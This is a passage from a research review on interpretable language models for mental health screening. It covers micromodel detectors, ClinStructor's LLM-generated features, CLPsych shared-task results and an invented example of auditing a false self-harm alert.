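The best-developed mental health example of the design that Joyce and colleagues recommend is in *Micromodels for Efficient, Explainable, and Reusable Systems* (Lee, An and colleagues, 2021). They built 20 small detectors, called micromodels, for things such as self-blame, poor appetite and loss of concentration. Eight are keyword lists and one is a support vector machine. The other 11 each have a list of 37 to 220 example sentences. A version of BERT turns sentences into vectors, and the detector reports a match if a new sentence's similarity to any example is at least 0.85 on the scale they used.

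To collect examples, the researchers first ran hand-written patterns, such as a first-person pronoun as the subject of a negative word, on posts from a depression forum. They then used BERT to search for sentences with a similar meaning that the patterns had missed, added these, and repeated the search.

For each person, the software calculates the share of posts that match each detector and looks for periods when matches cluster. A model called an explainable boosting machine turns these numbers into a score:

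z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

This model resembles logistic regression, except that each feature has a curve instead of a single weight. A few curves can depend on two features. Developers can plot every curve and see how much each feature added to a given person's score. Training on a new task changes the curves but not the detectors, so it cannot make a detector stop matching its name.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on data from CLPsych, a workshop on language technology and clinical psychology that sets shared tasks for research teams. The 2015 task used the tweets of 1,146 people. These are AUCs, and the fourth column gives the better of the two original entries that reported an AUC:

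| Task | Logistic regression | Convolutional network | Best 2015 entry | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression or neither condition | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.904 | 0.821 |
| PTSD or neither condition | 0.817 | 0.850 | 0.916 | 0.936 |
| Depression or PTSD | 0.785 | 0.870 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

The micromodels beat the logistic regression on all three tasks, and they needed only a quarter to a half of the training data to come close to their best scores. But they scored well below the best entry at recognising depression.

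One of the published curves casts doubt on part of this success. The organisers labelled people as cases if they mentioned a diagnosis in a tweet, then removed those tweets. Yet the score for depression rises sharply if just one remaining tweet matches the detector for statements of a diagnosis. The model may therefore rely partly on traces of the labelling method, the same shortcut that people can find by inspecting readable weights. A developer could test this by removing the detector and measuring how much performance drops, but Lee and colleagues present the curve only as an example of an explanation.

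They then applied the same 20 detectors, unchanged, to the 2019 task, which sorted Reddit users into four levels of suicide risk. One of the original entries used contextual embeddings, the kind of vector that BERT produces, and so comes closest to a pure transformer. The scores are macro-F1:

| Posts the systems could use | Micromodels | Entry with contextual embeddings | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
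| Only those in a forum about suicide | 0.395 | 0.477 | 0.481 |
| Those and posts in other forums | 0.274 | 0.261 | 0.457 |
| Only those in other forums | 0.255 | 0.159 | 0.268 |

The micromodels fell furthest behind the best entry where people wrote openly about suicide and came close to it where they did not. All the scores in the last row are too low for clinical use.

LLMs can now fill in features without lists of examples. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) predicted whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. An LLM read 1,000 admission notes and proposed 20 questions for each, such as "What is the patient's age?" Software merged the duplicates and kept the 50 questions the LLM had rated most important overall. The LLM then answered all 50 for every patient, writing "N/A" where the note gave no answer. A smaller LLM predicted death from the answers alone.

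The best model in one family had an AUC of 0.869 using the answers and 0.882 using the full notes. The best model in the other family had an AUC of 0.860 using the answers and 0.889 using the notes. With the smallest models, using the answers instead of the notes lowered AUC by up to 0.043. Between 40% and 50% of the answers were "N/A", and one model did almost as well with the ten top-ranked questions (0.849) as with all 50 (0.854).

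The loss of accuracy is small, but the system is less interpretable than the micromodels. A clinician can read the 50 answers and remove a question that should not count, but cannot see how much each answer affected the prediction, because the final predictor is itself an LLM. Some answers are also free text, so a fact that the developers meant to exclude could reappear in the answer to another question. K and colleagues suggest replacing the last step with a network that scores each answer separately and adds the scores. That would be a fairer test of the design, though the loss of accuracy might be larger.

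In *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs vote on the dominant mental state in each of a person's posts. Trained classifiers then used features based on the votes to predict when the person's mental health changed. The system ranked first in one of the two tasks on mental states and fourth in predicting change.

### Tracing a wrong alert to its source

Suppose a hospital adapts the micromodels to flag notes that record a patient's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and runs them on the invented note: "Denies suicidal thoughts. Brother took an overdose in 2019." The detectors now look at sentences instead of posts. The numbers are invented, and to keep the sum short there are only two features:

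| Part of the score | Matching sentences | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Self-harm | 1 of 2 | +2.6 | 0.6 |
| Low mood | 0 of 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

A total of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60, so the software wrongly flags the patient. An auditor would start with the largest contribution, self-harm, and find that the matching sentence is the one about the brother. It matched because its similarity to "I took an overdose last year", the closest example in the detector's list, is 0.88, just over the threshold.

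The auditor now knows that the error comes from the detector, which ignores who took the overdose. The curves are not at fault, since an overdose by the patient should raise the score. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would remove this match, but probably also some true ones. It would be better to run ConText's family triggers on each matching sentence before counting it. With no match, the self-harm curve might contribute −0.3, lowering the total to −2.5 and the probability to 0.08.

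If the note had read "Took an overdose in 2009" and the hospital wanted only recent episodes, the detector would correctly identify self-harm, and the error would come from the choice of features, none of which records dates. A transformer that read the whole note would output only the 0.60 in both cases, so its developers would have to guess which repair it needed.

The auditor could not find out why BERT's vectors for the two sentences were so similar. For this repair it did not matter.

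### Whether a named feature is only another opaque judgement

The main objection to this design is that its rules still depend on a neural network whose decisions are hard to check. In a result such as "Self-harm: 1 of 2 sentences", the network labels each sentence, so the count can be wrong even if the addition is right. A detector's name can also mislead. Lee and colleagues' "victimhood" detector picks out sentences that resemble its 73 examples, whether or not they express victimhood.

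A clinician can check each extracted feature against its source sentence. This works well for features such as a recorded overdose, but less well for features that require interpretation. Two psychologists could read the same post and disagree about whether it shows "all-or-nothing thinking", one of the features the network detects, so comparing the feature with the text would not settle whether the network was right.

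Missed features are again harder to catch. If a note contains "Says he won't be here at Christmas" and the self-harm detector finds no match, the table shows a zero and points to no sentence. A hospital could have staff read a random sample of whole notes and publish each detector's precision and recall, as the Maudsley does for its applications. Lee and colleagues tested only the complete system, because they found it hard to build a varied, accurately labelled test set for each detector.

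More features also mean more errors. If an LLM answered each of ClinStructor's 50 questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, all 50 answers would be right for only about 8% of patients (0.95⁵⁰). Most single mistakes would hardly change the prediction, but clinicians are unlikely to check 50 answers per patient to find the mistakes that matter. A model with ten features would be much easier to check, and the result with ten questions suggests it could be nearly as accurate.

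### Making an LLM quote its evidence

The simplest way to make an LLM's label checkable is to require the model to quote the text that supports it, as the Oxford team did with Gemma. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to find such quotations. Teams received the posts of 125 Reddit users and the suicide risk level that experts had assigned to each user, and had to pick out the passages that supported that level. Two trainees in clinical psychology had marked the correct passages.

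The main score was recall, calculated from a measure of similarity in meaning that runs up to 1:

recall = (1/|E|) × Σ max similarity(e, h)

The sum runs over each passage e in E, the set of passages that the trainees marked, and the maximum picks the quotation h closest to e. The organisers also reported a recall adjusted for length, which is half the unadjusted recall if a system quotes twice as many words as the trainees marked.

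Teams chose their quotations in very different ways:

| How the system chose passages | Recall | Precision | Adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier for sentences, with an LLM as backup | 0.944 | 0.906 | 0.489 |
| LLM with worked examples | 0.943 | 0.916 | 0.527 |
| N-gram model, quoting whole sentences | 0.939 | 0.890 | 0.390 |
| Attention weights of a neural network | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.784 |
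| SHAP applied to a transformer | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.630 |

Sandu, Mihailescu and Nisioi (2024) built the n-gram model in *Cheap Ways of Extracting Clinical Markers from Texts*. They trained a logistic regression on runs of two to four words from 186 posts, ranked the n-grams by their contribution to the score, and quoted the sentences that contained the top ones. Their LLM had slightly lower recall (0.935) than the n-gram model but higher adjusted recall (0.553). On the same server, the n-gram approach took under a minute for all 125 users, including training, and the LLM took three and a half hours.

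The test was probably too easy to show differences between the methods. The posts came from a forum about suicide, so many sentences in them were relevant, and the logistic regression found good passages although it was poor at classifying posts. Recall can also rise when a system quotes too much. When Sandu and colleagues ran their LLM eight times per post and kept overlapping quotations, recall rose from 0.935 to 0.941, but a clinician would have had more to read. *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data*, an entry in the 2025 competition, describes a recall-based score there too, again with a second version that accounts for length.

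Teams could also combine readable and opaque steps. *Archetypes and Entropy* compared posts with example statements that a clinician can read, based on theories of suicide, and with the outputs of language models. Using both worked significantly better than using either alone, with a recall of 0.906. Sandu and colleagues got their best summaries when the n-gram model chose the sentences and an LLM summarised them. These summaries scored 0.081 on a scale where 0 means no contradiction of the experts' summary, compared with 0.104 when the LLM worked from the full posts and 0.238 when a simple algorithm joined the chosen sentences together.

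None of these scores shows that a quotation explains a system's judgement, because experts, not the systems, set the risk levels. Chim and colleagues say that the task cannot support claims about explanation. The entry based on SHAP did include its own classifier. In *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, Preiss and Chen (2024) fine-tuned a transformer that assigned the right one of four risk levels 51% of the time. They checked a quarter of the passages it had relied on according to SHAP and considered 88% acceptable, so sensible quotations can evidently accompany a classifier that is wrong about half the time. The entry's low recall is partly due to passages they left out of their submission.

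Software can automatically reject any label whose quotation does not appear in the note, which guarantees that the quoted words are there. LLMs do not guarantee this unaided. Most teams had to match the quotations to the original posts afterwards, because the models sometimes invented text or corrected people's spelling.

Such a check would still accept "took an overdose in 2019" as evidence of the patient's self-harm, because those words appear in the invented note, even though the passage leaves out the word "Brother". Preiss and Chen found many sentence fragments among their passages and suggest extending each one to the complete sentence. This lowers a system's score under the competition's length adjustment, but a nurse who sees the whole sentence can dismiss the alert at once.
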